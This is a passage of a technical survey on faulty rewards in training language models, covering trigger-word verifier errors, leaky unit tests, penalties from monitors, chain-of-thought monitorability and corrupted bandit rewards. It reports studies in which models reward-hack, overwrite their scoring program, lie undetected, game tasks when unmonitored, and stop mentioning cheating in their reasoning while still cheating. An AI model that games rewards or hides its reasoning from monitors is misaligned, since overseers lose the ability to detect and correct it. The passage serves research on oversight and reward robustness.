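The two trigger words had very different effects because the models associated them with different ways of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" started their answers with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. Writing code had correlated with correct answers when Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted MATH-500, so the same habit can help one model on one task and severely hurt another model's performance on a different task.

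The Qwen model rewarded for "Certainly" still solved 90.0% of the questions within 16 attempts, about the same as the error-free model's 91.0%. The model rewarded for "python" solved 4.0%. These outcomes held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

The size of the error did not predict the damage. In one test, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models, especially OLMo, did worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides. The researchers suggest that the one-sided error taught the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

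### Predicting which triggers do damage

To explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python", Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

S_t is the set of attempts that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage a perfect verifier would assign to each attempt. A positive value means that attempts with the trigger are right more often than average.

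They measured this for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's attempts. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, with a verifier that accepted anything containing it. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
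| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau. A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase whose conditional advantage was also negative did no harm, because the model learned to solve the problems without it.

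Gupta and Joshi summarise the predictor as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. This product is the covariance between containing the trigger and earning the true advantage, so its sign shows whether honest rewards would initially make the trigger more or less common. But it doesn't work as a simple score. The products for "let me verify" and "reason step by" are −0.008 and −0.017, which differ only twofold, yet one trigger did no harm and the other led to near-total failure. Egashira and colleagues treat conditional advantage and initial frequency as separate factors, which fits their results better.

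The arithmetic example suggests why a trigger's frequency matters so much. A rare trigger spreads slowly at first, while the model gets better at honest work. Once honest attempts nearly always succeed, the trigger offers almost no extra reward. In the experiments, honest accuracy started near 20% and could rise above 85%, so a trigger could spread only if it did so early.

The same reasoning fits a further test that varied how often the "python" error occurred. When it occurred in 80% of cases, training was badly delayed but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on true rewards, so it would be the same at any error rate. A better explanation is that an exploit that works half the time earns less reward than genuine attempts once those succeed more than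 half the time.

A model also can't exploit a trigger it never produces. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and its results were close to those with a perfect verifier.

### False negatives the model learned to avoid

Models can also learn to avoid systematic false negatives. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so almost no attempt earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than with the milder errors.

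Avoiding a false negative is usually harmless because the attempt must still be right to earn a reward. A false positive removes that requirement.

The two kinds of error can also interact. In one case, the verifier rejected English answers and accepted wrong answers containing "Certainly", with rejection taking priority when both rules applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same rules.

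### Leaky unit tests

Egashira and colleagues chose the errors themselves, so their results don't show whether models exploit the errors that verifiers already have. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* with MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version adds about 105 tests per problem, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept.

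Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 of the problems with GRPO. Half the runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and half rewarded programs that passed the extra ones. Everything else was the same, with five random seeds for each reward. Zhang preregistered the comparison, specifying that the original tests would count as harmful if models trained with them scored more than 1.5 percentage points lower on other problems than models trained with the extra tests.

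After 400 steps, models trained on the original tests had received 8.4 points more reward during training than models trained with the extra tests. On 292 other problems, scored with the extra tests, they were only 0.20 points behind. The upper confidence limit for that gap was 0.75 points, half the allowed margin.

The models did not learn to exploit the weak tests more as training went on. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no significant trend. Zhang found no increase in two other model families either, including in new runs of 800 steps, but for one of those families the 800-step runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

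Part of the explanation is that Zhang confirmed only 48% of the 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs as wrong programs. Most of the others came from faults in the extra tests or from other causes unrelated to the model's reasoning. The real errors could still have affected learning, because in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so false positives received all the positive advantage.

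The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Sixteen attempts per problem before training predicted where the false positives would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors and did not teach new ones. The experiments covered short problems and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model might still find a way to exploit the tests.

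### When a policy exploits an error

False positives were common in MBPP, so a high error rate alone doesn't make an error exploitable. How widely a single trick works probably matters more. A model that learns to write "python" can earn a reward on every question, whereas a bug that gets past three tests for one problem seldom helps with another. On the problem that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A wrong program that passes also earns no more than a right one, so the model gains nothing by preferring it on problems it can solve.

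Natural verifiers can contain errors that a policy can exploit on any prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that approved common opening phrases, and a policy trained on its verdicts wrote "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit nothing.

Whether a policy finds such a trick also depends on what it learned earlier. In a test where models could overwrite the program that scored them, two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. In a second version, six models first imitated solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

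### Using a trusted verifier on some steps

A perfect verifier may be impractical to use at every step, so Egashira and colleagues alternated one with the faulty verifier. When they used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed, though more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step.

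The arithmetic example gives a similar threshold. If a trusted verifier scores a share f of the steps, the phrase receives an average reward of 1 − f, while worked answers still receive 0.6. The phrase has a lower average reward than worked answers only when f is above 0.4.

Despite the trusted verifier, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the trusted steps. Those steps repair the policy's accuracy but leave the faulty verifier's error in place, and the trigger could do harm again if the trusted checks stopped.

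Trusted verdicts can help more if developers use them to find the error. This approach is closer to that of the learner in Everitt and colleagues' work, which uses independent feedback to work out which rewards to believe. In the arithmetic example, checking about 180 accepted attempts at the start of training gives a 95% chance of finding the phrase. By the time a fifth of accepted attempts contain the phrase, 20 checks give a 99% chance, and the true reward has fallen only from 0.59 to 0.52. Developers can then fix the bug and resume training from an earlier copy of the model.

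For MBPP, Zhang found that repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the false positives. Fixing a language-model judge is harder. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched a judge's likely outputs for tokens that fooled it, then retrained the judge on them. False positives fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, but a new search found tokens that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

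## Penalties that reach only detected behaviour

A developer who learns that a model is cheating by taking shortcuts can subtract a penalty of L points from its reward whenever a monitor (a program, a person or another model) catches one. If the monitor catches a share d of shortcuts, the expected penalty for each shortcut is d × L. A model that takes shortcuts on a share s of its attempts therefore loses an average of s × d × L points per attempt.

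Suppose honest work earns 0.6 on average, a shortcut always earns 1, and the penalty is 2. The table shows several ways a model could behave.

| Behaviour | Shortcuts | Share caught | Reward before penalty | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Half as many shortcuts | 10% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Half as many caught | 20% | 25% | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
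| No shortcuts | 0% | none to catch | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only shortcuts, never caught | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A model can halve its penalty by misbehaving half as often or by being detected half as often. Reducing detection earns it more because it keeps the extra reward from its shortcuts. An undetected shortcut and a right answer from honest work both earn exactly 1, so the reward cannot teach the model to prefer the honest answer.

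Monitors also make false alarms. If a monitor flags a share f of honest attempts, and a shortcut earns g more than honest work before penalties, honest work pays better when

$$(d - f)\,L > g$$

The difference d − f is Youden's J for the monitor. In the example g is 0.4, so if the monitor catches 10% of shortcuts and makes no false alarms, the penalty must exceed 4 to deter them. With 5% false alarms the penalty must exceed 8, and honest work then earns less than 0.2 on average. If J is zero, no penalty is large enough to deter shortcuts.

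### How the detection rate falls during training

Like a verifier's error rate, the detection rate can change during training. Suppose 15% of attempts use a conspicuous shortcut that the monitor catches 90% of the time, and 5% use an inconspicuous one that it catches 10% of the time. With a penalty of 2 and no false alarms, the conspicuous shortcut earns −0.8 on average and the inconspicuous one earns +0.8, while honest work earns 0.6.

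At the start, the monitor catches 70% of all shortcuts, and the penalty is large enough that shortcuts earn less than honest work on average. The expected reward is 0.40, so the advantage is −1.2 for conspicuous shortcuts, +0.2 for honest work and +0.4 for inconspicuous shortcuts. Honest work gains the most probability at first because it is far more common. But once the conspicuous shortcuts have almost disappeared, the expected reward rises above 0.6, and the advantage of honest work becomes negative.

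The table follows the average policy-gradient update with a step size of 1.

| Updates so far | Attempts using a shortcut | Attempts penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14% |
| about 60 | 3% | 1% |
| about 280 | 20% | 2% |

After 280 updates, shortcuts are as common as at the start, but the model receives about one-sixth as many penalties. The information that penalties give about whether an attempt used a shortcut has fallen from 0.41 to about 0.06 bits per attempt. A developer who counted only penalties would think the problem was nearly solved. A penalty of 5 would have prevented the relapse, since inconspicuous shortcuts would have earned only 0.5, but it would still fail against any shortcut that the monitor caught less than 8% of the time.

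### Penalties on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that standard training rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning can contain things that would lose reward in the answer, such as a plan to cheat. Models that exploit a faulty test often state the plan openly in their reasoning, so a monitor that reads it can catch cheating that is hard to see in the answer. A penalty based on what the monitor finds depends directly on the text, so a model can avoid it by no longer writing about a shortcut while still using it.

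Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in March 2025 with a reasoning model trained on programming tasks. According to Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, a monitor penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, and the researchers used the true record of cheating only for evaluation. They could therefore count the shortcuts that the penalty missed. The penalty produced a more capable and better-behaved model with light optimisation, but with heavy optimisation the model still cheated at a significant rate and its reasoning no longer revealed the intent. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) notes that the same study had found monitoring the reasoning more effective than monitoring outcomes alone, so heavy optimisation damaged the better source of evidence.

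Google later observed a similar change by accident in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An excerpt posted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) adds that features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common.

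The 61% describes wording, not the number of shortcuts. If openly discussed shortcuts had fallen by 61% while the silent share rose to 36.4%, the total would have fallen by almost half, which is hard to reconcile with the 26% rise in suspicious features. If the total instead rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, silent shortcuts would have increased from 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. These counts are rough because the features measure shortcuts indirectly.

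The wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although the comparison involves only two runs.

### Experiments with different detection rates

Cundy and Gleave varied the detection rate. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted information the model had been given. They trained a lie detector on the model's activations. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. They used these values to simulate people's choices between answers, fitted a reward model to those choices, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO.

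If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3d, so lying should stop being the better choice once d exceeds one-third. In the experiments, though, the models still lied in the great majority of answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the dataset.

| Training method | Lies in the dataset that the detector caught | Lies told after training |
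|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

At a 57% detection rate, a typical lie from the dataset would have earned an average reward of only 0.29. But the trained model's lies were not typical, and almost all of its answers fell below the detector's threshold. As in the example with two shortcuts, the penalty had to be large enough to deter the lies the model could learn to tell, rather than the average lie at the start of training.

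At 95% detection, the penalty reduced lying itself. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model did not learn to reward undetected lies because the data contained so few of them. They also found that a more powerful reward model, trained to predict the assigned points, generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. The more powerful model reproduced the flawed reward more accurately, which gave the policy better information about the flaw.

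With DPO, the lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. DPO learns from stored pairs of answers, so the model never gets to test which of its own lies earn a reward. Penalising drift from an honest reference model also reduced lying. With GRPO and a detection rate of about 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when Cundy and Gleave used a weak drift penalty, but lying fell towards zero as they strengthened it.

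These results come from one dataset with simulated preferences, and the models had already been trained to be honest. The 70% threshold may differ in other settings, particularly for a model that already tends to deceive or explores more widely.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Another way to keep a penalty effective is to stop the reasoning from losing its connection to the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much a monitor can gain by reading it. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y whether the output misbehaves. Compared with an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt, an ideal monitor that also reads the reasoning can be more accurate by at most

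$$\sqrt{2\,I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

where the mutual information is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reasoning carries 0.03 bits about misconduct, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. If a penalty has removed every trace of misconduct from the reasoning, the gain is zero.

Their remedy is an extra reward for reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For output o and reasoning z, it is based on

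$$\log \pi(o \mid x, z) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o \mid x, z_k)$$

where the sum covers the reasoning from all n attempts at the same problem. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.5 after its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.1 after the reasoning from the whole group. The expression is then log 5, or 2.3 bits. It is zero if swapping the reasoning makes no difference. The calculation needs no labels for misconduct, but the reasoning could earn this reward by predicting harmless details of the output, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch cheating.

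The researchers tested the idea on short programming problems. The model saw two tests and earned its task reward by passing them, while a hidden third test helped show whether it had solved the problem or only fitted its code to the visible tests. When the researchers added a reward from a monitor of the model's reasoning, cheating fell for about 400 steps and then returned, much as in the calculation with two kinds of shortcut. When they also rewarded informative reasoning, cheating fell and stayed low. The same penalty can have a lasting effect when another part of the reward preserves the evidence it depends on.

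In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) then tried to repair a model that had already learned to cheat without revealing it. They trained it further to write informative reasoning, without feedback from any monitor, and measured how well a fixed monitor could detect the remaining cheating.

| Further training | Cheating caught | False alarms | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% | −0.015 |
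| Informative reasoning | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.344 |
| Informative reasoning, with a limit on how outputs change | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.335 |

Before the repair, the monitor flagged honest work more often than cheating, so a penalty of any size based on it would have slightly favoured cheating. The version with a limit also produced the highest share of genuinely correct programs, 48.6%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the detection rate to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the improvement.

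The reward for informative reasoning is also ambiguous, because a model can earn more of it either by describing a shortcut that it still takes or by switching to a different solution and giving reasoning that matches it. Both changes help a monitor, but only switching solutions can directly reduce misconduct.

### What developers should penalise

Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accidental run as an example of why. The policy preserves the reasoning as evidence but gives up a direct way to discourage plans that appear only there. If a model describes a shortcut and then earns full reward for taking it, training reinforces the shortcut. Developers can still use what they read to repair the faulty test, which removes the reward for both noticed and unnoticed shortcuts.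 Korbak and colleagues warn that, over many training runs, even this could favour less revealing reasoning, because developers would repair only the faults that models discuss.

Anwar and colleagues found that training on the task reward alone could make a model's reasoning less revealing, even without a penalty on that reasoning. In their later work, training a 120-billion-parameter model for 200 steps to reason more briefly lowered a rating of how complete and readable its reasoning was from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

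If training penalises only outcomes, such as a program that special-cases its tests, a model can't avoid the penalty just by changing its reasoning. But the penalty misses misconduct that the output doesn't show, and undetected cases still earn full reward. Penalising outcomes can also affect the reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good may make the reasoning look better too.

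The case for penalties with strong detection is based on results like those at 95% detection. Cundy and Gleave recommend catching more than 90% of lies, limiting exploration, penalising drift from an honest model and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for adaptation. But in their experiments, raising the detection rate from about 68% to 91% increased false alarms from 0.1% to 1% of truthful answers. They also doubt that developers of the largest reasoning models could use such a strong drift penalty. A monitor used in training also becomes less trustworthy as an independent check.

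Detection must be hard to predict as well as reliable. Suppose a monitor covers half of all tasks and catches 90% of shortcuts there, with a penalty of 2 for each one caught. A shortcut earns 0.1 on average across all tasks, well below the 0.6 for honest work. But a model that can tell which tasks are monitored still earns 1 for every shortcut on the others, so it learns to work honestly only when monitored. This concern is realistic because *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's willingness to game a task depends on its beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader is. Varying the monitors and checking tasks at random would make it harder for a model to learn which tasks are monitored, but each additional monitor requires computation and may add false alarms.

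The evidence against heavy penalties on reasoning is stronger than the evidence that good detection makes them safe, because the harmful pattern appeared at OpenAI, at Google and in the programming experiments. This evidence does not justify an absolute ban on such penalties. Korbak and colleagues accept that a large improvement in alignment could be worth a small loss of monitorability, and that a firm commitment to leave reasoning untouched might rule out useful safety methods. To make that trade, a developer needs a measure of misconduct that doesn't depend on the penalised reasoning, such as the hidden third test. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes another option, in which Turpin and colleagues trained models to admit when they exploit a reward. The training made undetected exploitation less common, and it rewards the disclosure that a penalty on reasoning discourages.

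## Rewards altered by an opponent

Most of the reward errors described so far came from bugs, weak tests and human mistakes, but an opponent can deliberately place errors where they do the most damage. Researchers use "adversarial" for two different problems of this kind. In an adversarial bandit problem, the opponent sets the rewards and the learner really receives them, as when a rival's traffic slows down a delivery route. In a corrupted-reward problem, each action has a stable true reward and the opponent changes only what the learner sees, as when a competitor posts fake reviews of a good restaurant.

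### When the opponent's rewards are what counts

A bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), is a single-step task that repeats. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K actions and sees the reward for that action only. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) assumes nothing about how the rewards arise, except that they lie within a fixed range. Its motivating example is a sender who must repeatedly choose a route through a communication network when the transmission costs follow no known pattern.

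It is convenient here to count losses between 0 and 1, such as delays, instead of rewards. If ℓ is the loss and Iₜ is the action picked in round t, the regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{I_t,t} \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i,t}$$

This compares the learner with whichever single action would have been best over all T rounds.

If a learner follows a fixed rule without any randomness, an opponent who knows the rule can predict every choice and make the learner do badly. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a simple strategy for this. If the learner is about to pick action 1, the opponent gives action 2 a loss of 0 and every other action a loss of 1. If the learner is about to pick any other action, the opponent gives action 1 a loss of 0 and every other action a loss of 1. The learner therefore loses T over T rounds. Actions 1 and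 2 together lose only 1 per round, so the better of them loses at most T/2, and the learner's regret is at least T/2.

Choosing actions at random prevents this. The opponent may know the learner's probabilities but must set the losses without knowing which action the learner will draw.

### EXP3

Auer and colleagues' algorithm, EXP3, chooses at random and keeps a running estimate of each action's total loss. The difficulty is that the learner sees one loss per round. If it simply added up the losses it saw, an action that it picked one time in ten would appear to have a tenth of its real loss. EXP3 corrects for this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of picking that action:

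$$\hat\ell_{i,t} = \frac{\ell_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}} \text{ if the learner picked } i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a sender has three routes, and the delays in one round are as follows.

| Route | Probability | Delay | Estimate if picked | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the sender picks B, its estimates for the round are 0, 2 and 0. All three are wrong, but each is right on average over the possible draws, as the last column shows. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the method as converting partial feedback into "imaginary full information".

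The learner then sets each action's probability in proportion to exp(−η L̂), where L̂ is the action's estimated total loss and η is a step size. With η = 0.1, the estimated loss of 2 multiplies B's weight by 0.82, and the new probabilities are 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21.

For a version of EXP3 without extra random exploration, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* proves that the expected gap between the learner's loss and that of any fixed action is at most

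$$\frac{K\eta T}{2} + \frac{\ln K}{\eta}$$

The first term is the extra loss from reacting to noisy estimates, and it grows with the step size. It includes the factor K because the learner sees only one loss per round, and the average of 1/p over the learner's own choices is always K. The second term is the extra loss from moving slowly away from the initial equal probabilities. The best step size makes the two terms equal, giving a bound of √(2TK ln K). With three routes, the bound is about 257 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.026 per round, and it falls to 0.0026 per round over a million rounds.

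No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even when the losses are random and no opponent chooses them. Suppose one action is better than the others by about √(K/T). Over T rounds, the learner must try at least one of the K actions no more than T/K times, which is too few to detect such a small advantage, so its regret is of order √(KT).

### What low regret does not promise

A learner can have low regret and still have high loss. Suppose one route is clear on odd days and blocked on even days, and another is the reverse. Either route alone is blocked half the time, so a sender who is delayed on half of all days has almost no regret, although someone who knew the pattern would never be delayed. Auer and colleagues point out that no learner can match every possible sequence of actions. They prove a weaker guarantee, a bound on regret that grows with the number of times the sequence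 switches actions.

The bound for EXP3 also applies to regret averaged over the learner's random choices, and a single run can be much worse. If the learner picks an action with probability 0.001 and sees a loss of 1, it adds 1,000 to that action's estimated total loss. A modified version, EXP3.P, deliberately biases the estimates and sometimes picks an action uniformly at random. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, its bound guarantees regret below about 2,130 in at least 99% of runs.

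Regret also ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different choices. Suppose an opponent gives no reward in the first round, then gives a reward of 1 in every later round if the learner's first choice was action 1, and 0 otherwise. A learner that started with action 2 receives no reward, yet its regret is zero, because both actions give 0 in each round it faced. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines policy regret, which takes these reactions into account. The paper shows that no bandit algorithm can guarantee that policy regret per round falls towards zero if the opponent remembers everything. If the opponent's memory is limited, the paper's method can convert any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret.

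### Tampering within a budget

The guarantee for EXP3 applies to the rewards that the learner observes, which an opponent may have altered. Someone who uses reviews to choose a restaurant cares about the true reward, which is the quality of the meal.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, modelled this case. Each action has a fixed distribution of true rewards r between 0 and 1, and an opponent replaces them with observed rewards r̃. The opponent's corruption budget C limits the total change:

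$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a \left|\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)\right| \le C$$

In each round, the opponent sees the true rewards and the learner's probabilities, but must change the rewards before the learner draws an action. The largest change in a round counts against the budget even if the learner picks a different action. In one of the paper's examples, a bot repeatedly searches for a term and never clicks on the advertisement shown, so that the advertisement looks unpopular and a competitor's takes its place.

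Tampering is most effective early, because of the hot stove effect. In the earlier example, a greedy learner chose between a safe option worth 0.5 and a better one that gave a reward of 1 four times out of five. If an opponent changes the better option's first reward from 1 to 0, the learner never tries it again. This uses 1 point of the opponent's budget, and the learner loses about 3,000 points over 10,000 attempts.

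Less naive algorithms have a similar weakness. Active arm elimination tries every action and permanently drops any whose average reward is clearly too low. Lykouris and colleagues show that corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to log T is enough to make it drop the best action. UCB algorithms also rely heavily on a few early observations. EXP3 is harder to mislead this way, but it learns slowly when nobody is tampering. Its regret bound is proportional to √T, which grows tenfold between 10,000 and a million rounds, while a bound proportional to log T grows by half.

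### Why some loss is unavoidable

No algorithm can avoid losing an amount of order C. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) prove this in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* with two actions, one always worth 1 and the other always worth 0. In each round, the opponent tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads.

Suppose action 1 is the good one in one world and action 2 is the good one in another. In both worlds, the opponent makes each action show a reward of 1 half the time, so the learner cannot tell the worlds apart from what it observes. Over 2C rounds, the opponent's changes total C on average. Averaged over the two worlds, the learner picks the bad action in half of those rounds, so it loses at least C in one of the worlds, even if it knows C in advance.

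This doesn't contradict the guarantee for EXP3. After the swaps, both actions and any learner have an average observed reward of 0.5, so observed regret is close to zero. A learner that picks each action half the time still loses 0.5 of true reward per round. Gupta and colleagues explain that the learner's large regret on unswapped rounds is offset by equally large negative regret on swapped ones.

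### Truth mixed with falsehood

An opponent who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to reverse each binary reward changes only about half of the rewards but leaves no information in them. An opponent who reversed every reward would change twice as many, but a learner who knew about the reversal could undo it.

Suppose an opponent intercepts a perfect verifier's verdicts before they reach the learner. The verifier judges 1,000 different answers, each equally likely to be right or wrong, and the opponent randomly reverses some share of the verdicts.

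| Verdicts reversed | Budget used | Youden's J | Bits left if the learner knows the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 250 | 0.5 | 189 |
| 50% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 750 | −0.5 | 189 |
| 100% | 1,000 | −1 | 1,000 |

If the opponent reverses either every verdict or none, a trusted check of one answer shows which, and all 1,000 verdicts become usable. If the opponent instead tosses a coin for each verdict to decide whether to reverse it, there are 1,000 separate facts to find, and a trusted check of one answer shows only whether that verdict was reversed. A one-time pad, a cipher that is impossible to break when used properly, hides a message the same way, by combining each bit with a secret coin toss.

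Reversing half the verdicts hides their information only if the learner can't predict which ones are reversed. If an opponent reversed every second verdict, a learner who found the pattern could recover everything.

The opponent who destroys the most information doesn't always do the most harm. As before, a learner that treats its rewards as correct gets steadily worse when J is negative but only drifts when J is zero. Inversion is therefore more dangerous than mixing if the learner never checks its reward source. A learner that does check can detect inversion and reverse it, so mixing is the greater danger.

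### Algorithms that limit the damage

Lykouris and colleagues protect a learner by running several copies of an elimination algorithm, called layers, in parallel. In each round, the learner picks one layer at random, choosing slower layers less often. The opponent must alter the rewards before knowing which layer will be used. If the opponent's budget is 100 points of corruption and the learner uses a layer in one round out of 100, that layer receives 1 point on average, too little to mislead it for long. The fast layers learn quickly when there is no tampering. When a slow layer rejects an action, the faster ones must drop it too, which limits how long a misled fast layer can keep choosing a bad action.

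The learner doesn't need to know C, but in this method's regret bound the budget multiplies the usual cost of learning. Gupta and colleagues replaced the multiplication with an addition. Their bound is of order

$$KC + \sum_{i \ne i^*}\frac{1}{\Delta_i}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where Δᵢ is the difference between the average rewards of the best action i* and action i. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 100, the term that contains C is 200. The corresponding term in the earlier bound is 2,000, again before constants and logarithms.

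Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"), works in periods of increasing length and never drops an action permanently. In each period it tries an action a number of times proportional to 1/Δ̂², where Δ̂ is the estimated gap between that action's reward and the best action's, based on the previous period. An action with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets 4 tries for every 100 given to one with an estimated gap of 0.1. Any corruption loses its influence over time because each period uses only the previous period's data and tries every action again.

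The factor K arises because the algorithm discards data from earlier periods. If the opponent makes the best action look worthless for one whole period, all K actions look equally good, and the algorithm has to try each of them many times in the next period. Gupta and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could avoid this factor without extra knowledge. They could remove it in special cases, such as when the algorithm is given C or the reward of the best action.

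BARBAR and the layered method both build on algorithms for honest rewards. In *Tsallis-INF* (2018), Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin instead adapted EXP3, an algorithm for rewards set by an opponent. Their version uses the same kind of loss estimates but replaces the exponential with an inverse square, so the probability of an unpromising action falls more slowly. Its regret is of order √T when an opponent sets all the rewards and of order log T when the rewards are honest, and it stays logarithmic when the corruption is small enough. The algorithm needs no advance information about which case applies. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) tightened the bound for corrupted rewards.

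Researchers have since extended the corruption budget to many other problems. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists versions in which the learner compares pairs of actions or several learners cooperate, and adds a version for ranked lists such as search results. Lykouris and different co-authors extended the approach to tasks with many steps. Tampering can do more damage in these tasks because a learner misled into avoiding an early step may never reach the states beyond it, and because an opponent may also be able to change which state follows an action.

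### Steering a learner towards a chosen action

All these guarantees assume that the opponent must act before the learner chooses. An opponent who acts after seeing the choice is far more powerful. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who intercepts each reward before it reaches the learner and wants the learner to keep picking a particular inferior action, the target. The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone and lowers the others just enough that the target looks best.

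They simulated this with two actions and two common algorithms, UCB and ε-greedy. ε-greedy is a greedy learner with forced exploration that becomes rarer over time.

| Learner | Rounds | Target picked without the attack | Target picked with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 10,000 | 6 | 9,994 |
| UCB | 10,000,000 | 156 | 9,999,998 |

The attacker had to change at most six rewards in the first case and two in the second. Jun and colleagues proved that the total change grows only in proportion to log T. The attacker doesn't need to know the true average rewards. But the analysis allows changes of any size, and the simulated attack on UCB began with a large change. A system that accepted only rewards between 0 and 1 would limit each change.

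The attack requires little total change to the rewards because a good bandit algorithm rarely tries actions that seem inferior. Once the better action looks bad, the attacker seldom has to intervene. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a large total change, because the attacker would have to alter the reward in almost every round.

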